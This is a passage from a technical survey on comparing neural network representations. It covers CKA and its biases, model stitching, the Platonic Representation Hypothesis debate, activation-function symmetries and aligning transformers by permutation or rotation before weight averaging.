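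In the last column, CKA falls to 0.71, even though rescaling a relu unit need not change what the network computes. A measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of individual units must also be unaffected by every other invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation.

### Finding the same layer in another network

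In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their starting weights, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the second. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched the layers correctly. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA and its variants between 1.4% and 15.1%, which is at best slightly better than guessing. On transformers, however, where every layer has the same width, all the measures did better than chance, and one form of CCA was among the best.

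The check is also easier to pass than it may sound, because a measure only needs to score the right layer above the wrong ones. The 99.3% result is evidence that networks go through similar stages from input to output, but it doesn't measure how similar those stages are or show that the networks have the same features at each one.

CKA between networks trained from different starting weights rose towards 1 as the layers became wider, and did so at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Loss barriers after reordering also shrink with width in many image classifiers, so both kinds of evidence suggest that wider networks are more alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks mostly shared the few directions along which activations varied most. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, which is the number of classes in CIFAR-10.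 This agreement may come from the task alone, as may the matches that Wang and colleagues found near the output.

Early layers are more informative in this respect. The early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and both were much less similar to the early layers of untrained networks.

### Whether units line up better than chance

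CKA cannot distinguish a network from a rotated copy of it, so it can't show whether single units match. Khosla and Williams tested this with soft matching, comparing two hypotheses. The "convergent basis" hypothesis is that networks trained from different starting weights arrive at similar units, while the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis is that they arrive at similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes.

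The test rotates one network's activations little by little:

1. Draw a random rotation Q.
2. Multiply the first network's activations by Q^α, where α = 0 means no rotation and α = 1 the full one.
3. Compute the soft matching score with the second network for each α.

The score was highest at α = 0 and fell steadily as the rotation increased. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference on average. The same pattern appeared in both early and late layers of ResNet-20 networks trained from different seeds, between ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams suggest that the ReLU is responsible, since it acts on each unit separately.

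The result agrees with the GPT-2 experiments, in which some units matched a single counterpart much better than they matched any rotated mixture. But the result is about averages, so a layer in which a tenth of the units match very well and the rest match no better than chance would also score higher before rotation than after.

### Strong directions and outliers

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ (the amount of variation along each principal direction of the first layer), uᵢ the matching eigenvectors, and μⱼ and wⱼ the same for the second layer. Then

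CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

CCA uses the same sum without the λ's and μ's, so a direction with ten times the variance of another counts ten times as much in CKA but the same in CCA.

CKA can make two rather different layers look almost identical. Suppose each network has a layer of 100 units, and every unit's activation is s + p. The signal s is common to all the units in both networks, while p is private to the unit. Both have variance 1, so half of each unit's variance is unrelated to the other network. The matrix of covariances between the two layers has 100 × 100 entries of 1, so its squared entries sum to 10,000. Within each layer, the covariance matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so its squared entries sum to 10,300. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,300, or 0.97. The mean squared canonical correlation is only about 0.01, because just one of the 100 directions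 matches.

Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting as an advantage because the largest directions are similar across seeds and mostly determine the distances between inputs. CCA gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their largest directions or only in their smallest. This argument works well for comparing how layers arrange typical inputs, but less well for interpretability, where many features of interest are rare. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.0001, so two networks could differ in thousands of such features with little effect on CKA.

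A single input can dominate the score in the same way. If one unit from each network is compared, and the two are uncorrelated over 1,000 inputs with variance 1 each, CKA is 0. Adding one input on which both units have an activation of 100 raises CKA to 0.83. Correlations between units have the same weakness. Scaling each input's activations to length 1 before the comparison prevents an input from dominating because its activations are large, but also discards any information in the overall strength of the response.

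### Layers with more units than inputs

Using too few inputs also distorts these scores. CCA is uninformative when units outnumber inputs. CKA is still usable, but it can score unrelated layers well above zero. For two layers of d units filled with independent, normally distributed random numbers, CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers score about 0.5 if they have 1,024 units and about 0.89 if they have 8,192. Real activations usually concentrate in fewer directions, which reduces this inflation.

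Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this affects several popular measures, including Procrustes distance. They also found that scores are inflated when researchers compare, as they often do, every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so they look more alike.

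Their remedy is to shuffle which inputs correspond. This keeps each layer's activations intact but destroys any real relationship between the two. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and report

calibrated score = max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 ),

where s is the original score. With τ = 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2. If the researchers report a maximum over layers, they take the maximum in every shuffle too. There are also corrections made for CKA alone, such as the unbiased version listed in the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Gröger and colleagues found that shuffling closely matched the existing analytical corrections.

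Some of the increase in similarity with width that Kornblith and colleagues reported may be inflation of this kind. Similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower, which suggests that inflation is not the whole explanation. Shuffling cannot remove similarity that both layers get from the images themselves, and an untrained network is a better control for that.

### When measures disagree

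The measures ignore different things, so they can support different conclusions about the same networks. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images. When they predicted brain activity from weighted sums of a network's units, the predictions were about equally accurate for convolutional networks and transformers, and across three visual pathways in the brain. Soft matching gave higher similarity scores to convolutional networks than to transformers, and to the pathway associated with recognising objects than to the other two. Gröger and colleagues cite several earlier evaluations in which the choice of measure also changed the conclusion.

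*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows a similar disagreement between CKA and a test of what a classifier can read from the activations. Mutlu trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST from identical starting weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, 1 − CKA averaged 0.139 over two layers, and the networks gave different answers on about 3% of the test images.

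More training did not remove the difference. In five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, 1 − CKA was 0.190, compared with 0.153 after 10,000 updates. The difference also persisted when both tasks used all ten digits and one task's images were rotated by 90 degrees. Replacing relu with a variant that lets a small signal through for negative inputs lowered the difference in all five pairs tested, but with so few pairs the evidence is only suggestive.

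Mutlu then froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on the activations of one layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, accuracy differed between the two training histories by an average of 0.09 percentage points. With 50, the gap was 0.58 points. Both networks had kept the information about the digits but arranged it differently, which mattered a little when labels were scarce.

A difference of 0.139 is hard to interpret. It corresponds to an average CKA of 0.86, which other researchers might well report as high similarity. Mutlu did not compare networks that learned the tasks in the same order from different seeds, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.139 comes from training order and how much would appear between any two runs. The networks were also small, and the experiments used a single simple dataset.

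### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws on similarity scores to propose that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. One reason the paper gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that do more tasks should have less room to differ. It also counts permutation alignment as supporting evidence, because separately trained networks of the same design often lie in the same low-loss region once their units are put in matching order.

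In their own experiments, Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network, then computes the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average over inputs. It doesn't change if a network's activations are rotated, or if the distances between them are stretched in a way that keeps their order. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks had higher scores with one another. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also had higher scores with image models.

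Four studies from 2026 re-examined this evidence. Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks come to agree on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the distances between them.

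Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an input's nearest neighbour was often not very close to it. With 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour of a car photo in an image model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car. The score held steady as the collection grew if the number of neighbours grew in proportion, or if both models took the same kind of input.

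The last two studies disagree about whether models converge beyond local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs in each model. Larger models agreed more on which links belong to this network, as they did on neighbours, but the trend flattened as the link lengths were required to match more closely. The paper concluded that models share large-scale as well as small-scale relations between inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. It also argued that the shuffling correction can remove a real trend when applied to the maximum over layers. In the LLaMA family of language models, this turned a trend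 of 0.68 into −0.85. At a fixed middle or final layer, the CKA trend kept its sign after correction. Shi, Han and colleagues consider the question still open.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, the similarity may reflect correlations that the models happen to share.

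Models with the same kind of input still agreed on neighbours in the larger collections. This finding is relevant to networks that differ only in their seed, because it makes their similarity harder to dismiss as a product of small test sets. It doesn't show whether the networks have the same units.

### What CKA adds to a successful alignment

Reordering a layer's units does not change its CKA with another layer. The score is the same for the order that weight matching finds as for a random order, so it cannot confirm that an alignment paired the right units. In the example with a shared signal s, every unit in one network has a correlation of 0.5 with every unit in the other, so no order is better than any other, but CKA is still 0.97.

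Networks can average well by keeping their active units apart, so a low barrier does not show that they represent their inputs in similar ways. A high CKA is evidence that they do, at least along their strongest directions, if it is corrected for chance and well above the CKA of untrained networks. Of the five meanings of "the same features", it supports a rough match up to rotation.

To test whether individual units match, one can compare the Procrustes distance between two layers with their distance under the best one-to-one pairing of units. The Procrustes distance is never larger, because every reordering of units is also a rotation or reflection. If both distances are small, the units match. If only the Procrustes distance is small, the layers match as a whole but their individual units do not, as with networks A and B above, where the Procrustes distance is 0 and the pairing distance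 is 0.77. Even a perfect match would not show what the later layers do with the activations.

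## Running one network's layers on another's activations

Model stitching feeds the activations from one network's early layers into another network's later layers and checks whether the combined network still performs the task. This directly tests whether the later layers can use the other network's activations, which a similarity score between two layers does not measure.

### How to stitch two networks

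1. Train two networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Join the two halves with a small connector, usually a matrix M and a list of constants c. It turns the sender's activations z into Mz + c.
4. Train only the connector.
5. Compare the stitched network's error on test data with the receiver's own. The increase is the stitching penalty.

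In convolutional networks, the connector applies the same M and c at every position in the image, so it can mix channels but can't move information from one position to another.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argue that model stitching has several advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but a connector can ignore those units. A stitching penalty of 3% is also easy to interpret, unlike the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8. Finally, stitching can work in one direction but not the other, which a symmetric score like CKA cannot show. The drawback is that the result depends on the task.

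### Stitching penalties across seeds

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced connectors of this kind. Their receiver was AlexNet, which has a 43% error on ImageNet. The senders were three networks of similar but not identical design, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on both. The table gives the stitched networks' errors on ImageNet.

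| Cut at | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| conv3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| conv4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| conv5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

When one network's later layers ran directly on another's activations, without a connector, the error was above 99%. With a connector at conv4, the error was only three points above that of an intact network when both networks had been trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues had found very few close counterparts among the conv4 units of similar networks, so a network can use another's layer even when few of their units match.

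Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their seeds to classify CIFAR-10 images. The architectures included ResNets of several widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer (which processes patches of an image). At every cut, the stitched network's error was within about 3% of the receiver's. The results were similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of images. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that this holds for almost all pairs of networks trained with SGD, a property they call stitching connectivity.

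A connector might do well by learning the task itself. A control experiment with an untrained network as the sender gave a high penalty, especially at later cuts. To do well, the connector therefore needs something the sender learned in training.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found much the same with a ten-layer convolutional network, ResNet-20 and Inception V1. Their worst result, from a cut after the first layer of ResNet-20, was 80% of the receiver's accuracy. For two Inception networks trained to recognise attributes of faces, the stitched network reached at least 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute gets 87.6% on the same scale, so this result is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. When the sender was trained on ImageNet instead, stitching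 at the last cut gave 97.0% of the receiver's accuracy, which keeps about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over guessing.

### Fitting the connector to the task or to the activations

There are two main ways to choose the connector. Task-loss matching chooses the M and c that give the stitched network the lowest loss. Direct matching ignores the task and minimises

Σ over inputs x of ‖M z_S(x) + c − z_R(x)‖²,

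where z_S and z_R are the sender's and receiver's activations at the cut. This is ordinary least squares, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradual training.

Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching worked well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at some, and overall it did much worse than task-loss matching. One reason is that least squares weights errors in every direction equally, while the receiving network may be much more sensitive to some directions than others. When they limited connectors to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, connectors trained on the task did better than ones that kept the directions of greatest variance.

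Improving accuracy can also conflict with matching the receiver's activations. During task-loss training, stitched accuracy rose while the CKA between the connector's output and the receiver's own activations fell. Csiszárik and colleagues then stitched a network to itself and trained the connector to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, so good stitching doesn't require high similarity. High similarity may still guarantee good stitching, since *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, a relative of CKA, to bound the error after stitching.

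In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small ResNets they could stitch a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the connectors were producing activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but happened to give similar results.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and repeated the layer-matching check of Kornblith and colleagues. They also ran the check within a single network, where every layer should be most similar to itself.

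| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, which have twelve. Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself.

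Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from unfamiliar ones. The detectors usually separated the output of task-loss connectors from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This sometimes happened even when the connector joined a layer to itself and was initialized as the identity. With direct matching, accurate stitched networks tended to have activations that the detectors classified as normal. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching, and suggest that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two layers are *not* similar.

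### Networks that use different information

Even a connector that produces normal activations can join networks that use different information. Suppose the sender is the toy network E, with units relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), and the receiver is A, which subtracts relu(x₂) from relu(x₁). On ordinary inputs, E's activations are (x₁ − x₂, 0). If the connector passes them on unchanged, A's output weights always give the right answer, so the penalty is zero even though E has lost information that A's units keep.

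Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that trained networks can also be stitched together when they rely on different features. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that either the colour or the digit's shape was enough to identify the class. They could then stitch a network that had learned to use only colour into one that had learned to use only shape, at any layer, without losing accuracy.

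The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They used a network trained on grey digits, with 99.0% accuracy, as the receiver, and trained and tested the connector on plain patches of colour. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut. They also replaced the sender with random noise in ten clusters, one per class, and this stitched successfully into the digit network.

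They suggest that stitching works in these cases mainly because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. The geometry supports this. If a layer has at least nine units, ten cluster centres will generally span nine dimensions, so some choice of M and c can send them to any ten points. The connector only has to send each cluster to activations that make the receiver give the desired answer, even if the labels have been scrambled. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself so that an image of a 7 was classified as an 8, and this worked particularly well at later layers.

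This objection matters most near the output, where a good classifier has already separated its classes. When Smith and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognises ten birds from their songs, accuracy was 15% at the first cut (chance is 10%) and 88% just before the final layer. The birdsong network itself reached 78%. A low penalty at an early layer of a natural-image network is therefore better evidence of shared features than one at a late layer. The colour patches don't contradict this, because they form ten clusters before entering the network.

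Failures are also hard to interpret. A high penalty may mean that no good connector exists, or only that training didn't find one. Csiszárik and colleagues reduced this problem by starting training from the least-squares solution, which gave good results more reliably than a random start.

### Controls for misleading success

Smith and colleagues propose testing comparison methods on artificial tasks in which researchers know what information each network uses. If a method can't distinguish a network that uses colour from one that uses shape, its results should not count as evidence that two other networks use the same information.

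Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, instead change the data used to fit the connector. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for the original image. They fit the connector on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, it will respond differently to the synthetic images than to the originals, and the connector will learn the wrong mapping.

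In the toy networks, E has activations (3, 0) for both inputs (3, 0) and (1, −2), but A returns 3 for the first and 1 for the second. A connector fitted to A's output at (1, −2) would also make the stitched network return 1 at (3, 0), instead of the correct 3.

In experiments with ResNet-18, this method gave much more intuitive results than ordinary stitching for networks that relied on different cues. The experiments also suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them) are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching work had implied. The test is demanding because two networks may agree on every natural photograph and still respond differently to images made from noise. It comes closer than ordinary stitching to testing whether two networks perform the same computation, which is one of the five meanings of "the same features".

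### Using a reordering as the connector

Bansal and colleagues note that researchers can choose the type of connector based on which differences they want to ignore. A connector between two layers of 512 channels normally has 262,656 adjustable numbers. A connector limited to permutations could not mix units, so a low penalty would mean that the receiver can use the sender's individual units in place of its own. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tests connectors limited to the symmetries of a ReLU network.

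Indirect evidence suggests that a pure reordering would often fail. When Csiszárik and colleagues pushed connectors to have more zero entries, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply at around 80–90% zeros, and a permutation of 64 channels has 98.4%. Task-loss connectors lost less accuracy, but the researchers concluded that units usually don't correspond one to one.

Averaging two whole networks after reordering their units is more demanding than stitching them at one layer. Averaging changes the weights of every layer at once, with no trained connector to correct the mismatch, whereas stitching leaves the receiver's later layers intact. For example, the hidden layer of the toy network C is a rotated copy of A's on ordinary inputs, so a connector that undoes the rotation stitches them perfectly. But averaging A and C gives about 1.71 at (3, 1) instead of 2, however C's units are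 ordered.

Even when two networks' weights average well after reordering, stitching the networks with that permutation may not work. The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues averaged well because their active units hardly overlapped. To test whether a successful average reflects matching units, one can use the same reordering as a connector, with no further training. The stitched network should work if the units match, but if the active units don't overlap, the receiver's next layer will get almost no signal.

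Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, set a stricter standard than stitching at a single layer. They call the features of networks A and B functionally equivalent if there is an invertible map τ for each layer such that

τ_{ℓ+1}(z_B at layer ℓ+1) = A's layer ℓ+1 applied to τ_ℓ(z_B at layer ℓ).

At every layer, translating B's activations into A's format and then running A's next layer must produce B's next activations in A's format. Chen and colleagues argue that two networks have functionally equivalent features whenever a reordering makes them linearly connected, and they assume that the maps τ are permutations. The very wide networks are a difficult case for that assumption, but they are not a strict counterexample because they needed calibration to reach a low loss.

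Duplicate units within a single network can be merged. Two relu units with the same incoming weights w and the same outgoing weights v together contribute 2v·relu(w·x), and one unit with incoming weights 2w and outgoing weights v contributes the same. Chen and colleagues merged units with similar incoming and outgoing weights and found that this could remove many units from trained networks with little effect on performance. Larger networks had more duplicates. If two networks have different numbers of copies of a feature, an ordinary connector can add copies together or reuse one, which a permutation cannot do.

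## When the same features are rotated or share units

Permutation alignment can only reorder whole units, so it cannot undo a rotation that spreads one feature over several units. A failed match between units is therefore weaker evidence that two networks learned different features when the architecture lets features rotate more freely or when more features share each unit.

### What each activation function allows

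Let z be a layer's weighted sums and σ the nonlinearity that acts on each of them. Multiplying z by an invertible matrix A leaves the network's function intact if the next layer can undo the change. This requires a matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ and work it out for six functions.

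| Activation function | Allowed changes before the nonlinearity |
|---|---|
| None (identity) | any invertible matrix |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | reordering |
| Relu, and leaky relu (which lets a fraction of negative inputs through) | reordering and positive rescaling of units |
| Bell curve, proportional to e^(−x²/2) | reordering and sign flips |
| Power, xᵈ | reordering and any nonzero rescaling of units |

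Apart from the identity, none of these functions allows units to mix, and reordering is the one change that they all share.

To prove this for relu, let a₁ and a₂ be the first two columns of A. If z is −1 in position 1 and 0 elsewhere, the right side of the equation is zero and the left side is relu(−a₁), so a₁ has no negative entries. The same goes for the other columns. Now let z be s > 0 in position 1, −t < 0 in position 2 and 0 elsewhere. The right side is s·a₁ for every t, and the left side is relu(s·a₁ − t·a₂). If some row of A had positive entries in both columns, increasing t would change the left side but not the right. Each row therefore has only one nonzero entry, so A is a reordering with positive rescaling.

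Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. A random rotation lowered accuracy much more than a random reordering with rescaling, as expected if later layers can undo reordering and rescaling but not rotation.

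### Stitching with reordered units

The same researchers stitched 32 pairs of these networks, trained from different seeds to about 91.3% accuracy, using connectors that could only reorder and rescale channels. At all but one relu layer, the stitched networks came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy. The accuracy loss grew up to the third relu layer and shrank at the last. Connectors that allowed any linear map nearly recovered the original accuracy.

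Low-rank connectors did worse than reordering, even though a rank-1 matrix for n channels has 2n − 1 adjustable numbers and a rescaled reordering has only n (plus a choice among n! orders). This suggests that the correspondence between units is real. But the researchers chose the order by minimising the training loss, which can favour connectors that work without matching anything. A reordering is much less able to do this than a full matrix, so the result is stronger evidence than success with ordinary stitching.

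Godfrey and colleagues read the remaining gap as confirmation that units in networks trained from different seeds are not simply permutations of each other. They measured the similarity of the activations directly, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match up to reordering and rescaling, and got 0.62, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.49 at four increasing depths. By their formula, these scores correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.71, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.48 between paired channels. A version of the score that allows any rotation gave 0.77, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.58. If the networks differed only by a rotation, these scores would be close to 1, so rotation explains only part of the mismatch.

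### An argument for studying single units

Relu's symmetries also bear on whether single units are worth interpreting. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the unit axes are the only directions that these symmetries always map onto one another. If a network's representation respects the symmetries of its architecture, the axes of a relu layer are therefore special.

To test this, they used network dissection, which checks how well each unit's activations match predefined visual concepts. They gradually rotated the last residual layer of three ImageNet classifiers and counted the interpretable units. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation grew. It stayed the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at that point, and rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there.

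The two networks without the relu also had far fewer concept-detecting units, regardless of how their axes were oriented. The experiment therefore supports studying single units after a relu, but not in layers without an activation function. It does not test whether the interpretable units of one network have counterparts in another.

### Merging mixtures of units

Some merging methods combine several units at once, which goes beyond the symmetries of ReLU. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) proposes CCA Merge, which uses canonical correlation analysis to rewrite each unit of network A as a weighted combination of network B's units. In the vast majority of cases, the B unit most correlated with a given A unit got one of the five largest weights, and the second most correlated got one of the ten largest. CCA Merge therefore uses much the same correspondences as one-to-one pairing, but it also uses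 the second-best match, which one-to-one pairing leaves out.

Mixing units, however, changes what a relu network computes. For example, the toy network C has a hidden layer that is a rotated copy of A's on ordinary inputs. Rotating C's incoming weights by 45 degrees and adjusting its output weights to compensate turns C into A, so the two then average perfectly. But the original C returns 3 at (1, −2), while the rotated version returns 1. A successful merge of this kind is evidence that the networks have similar representations on ordinary data, but weaker evidence that they perform the same computation.

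*ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (2023) merges networks that learned entirely different tasks. A one-to-one pairing forces every unit to merge with a unit from the other network, even if the other network has nothing similar. ZipIt can also merge similar units within the same network, which leaves room for units that have no counterpart. In the paper's experiments, it significantly outperformed earlier methods in several settings. This success partly reflects redundancy inside each network, so it is weaker evidence of shared features than a successful one-to-one pairing would be.

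### The residual stream has no required axes

Transformers contain a layer where even an exact rotation is harmless. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention or feed-forward layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix W_in, and then adds its result back through another matrix W_out. If r is the stream and R is any invertible matrix, one can make the replacements

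r → Rr,  W_in → W_in R⁻¹,  W_out → R W_out.

Each layer then receives exactly the same input as before, because W_in R⁻¹Rr = W_in r. Normalization restricts R. With RMSNorm, which divides the stream by a measure of its overall length, R must be a rotation or reflection. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it depends slightly on the axes.

The architecture therefore does not favor aligning a feature with any one coordinate of the stream. A feature that points in a random direction among 1,280 coordinates has a component of only about 1/36 of its length along each. Yet in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-coordinate stream, and found that 20–60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values.

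Kurtosis can test whether features line up with individual coordinates. It is high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread in a set of numbers. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

They then tested several explanations:

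- Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that ignores the choice of axes did not remove the extreme values.
- Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the finished model does not need its axes.
- Training with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers gave equally good models. The stream's kurtosis was now 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations.
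- With a different rotation for every layer, the extreme values almost disappeared, so the layers seem to establish the preferred axes together.

After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected the training algorithm, Adam, but did not claim to have proved it. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly on a model of 12 million parameters trained on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD with momentum, which does not depend on the choice of axes, it stayed near 0, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. This is good evidence that Adam is the cause in small models, though it comes from one small architecture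 and dataset.

When the residual stream has preferred axes, reordering its coordinates can again help align networks. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so which coordinates become extreme should vary with the seed, and a reordering with sign flips could line them up across networks. But high kurtosis can come from a few dozen of the 1,280 coordinates, and the rest of the stream may still be rotated differently in every network.

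### Connecting transformers with rotations

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rotations matter by aligning pairs of transformers before averaging their weights. They reordered the feed-forward units and attention heads, and either reordered or rotated the residual stream. The networks were small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and two six-layer GPT-2-style models trained on books, all with Adam.

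| Alignment | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned from the loss, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned from the loss, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With rotations, the barrier between the vision transformers disappeared. For the language models, if the loss uses natural logarithms, a barrier of 1.58 means that the blended model typically gives the right next word about a fifth of the probability that the original models do. With a barrier of 0.41, it gives the right word about two thirds of that probability.

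The rows with learned alignments differ only in how they treat the stream, so they are the fairest comparison. They suggest that Adam's preferred axes are not enough to make the streams match coordinate by coordinate. However, a rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 adjustable parameters, and the algorithm set them by minimising the loss of the blended network. Some of the improvement may come from this extra freedom, just as a learned permutation can lower the barrier between image classifiers without aligning their strong directions.

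The other details are mildly reassuring. Theus and colleagues started the learned alignment from weight matching, and learning mostly made small corrections to the rotation, hardly changing the order of the heads and feed-forward units. They also describe the rotations found by weight matching as largely arbitrary, because their eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle. This is weak evidence against a reordering, since the eigenvalues of a large random permutation matrix are spread roughly evenly too. The difference between the two learned barriers is more informative.

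An attention head's weights can also be changed without changing its output. The head computes its attention scores from the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse leaves the scores unchanged. The same is true of the two matrices that determine what the head passes on. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) proposes using the rotation symmetry of attention to supplement existing merging methods.

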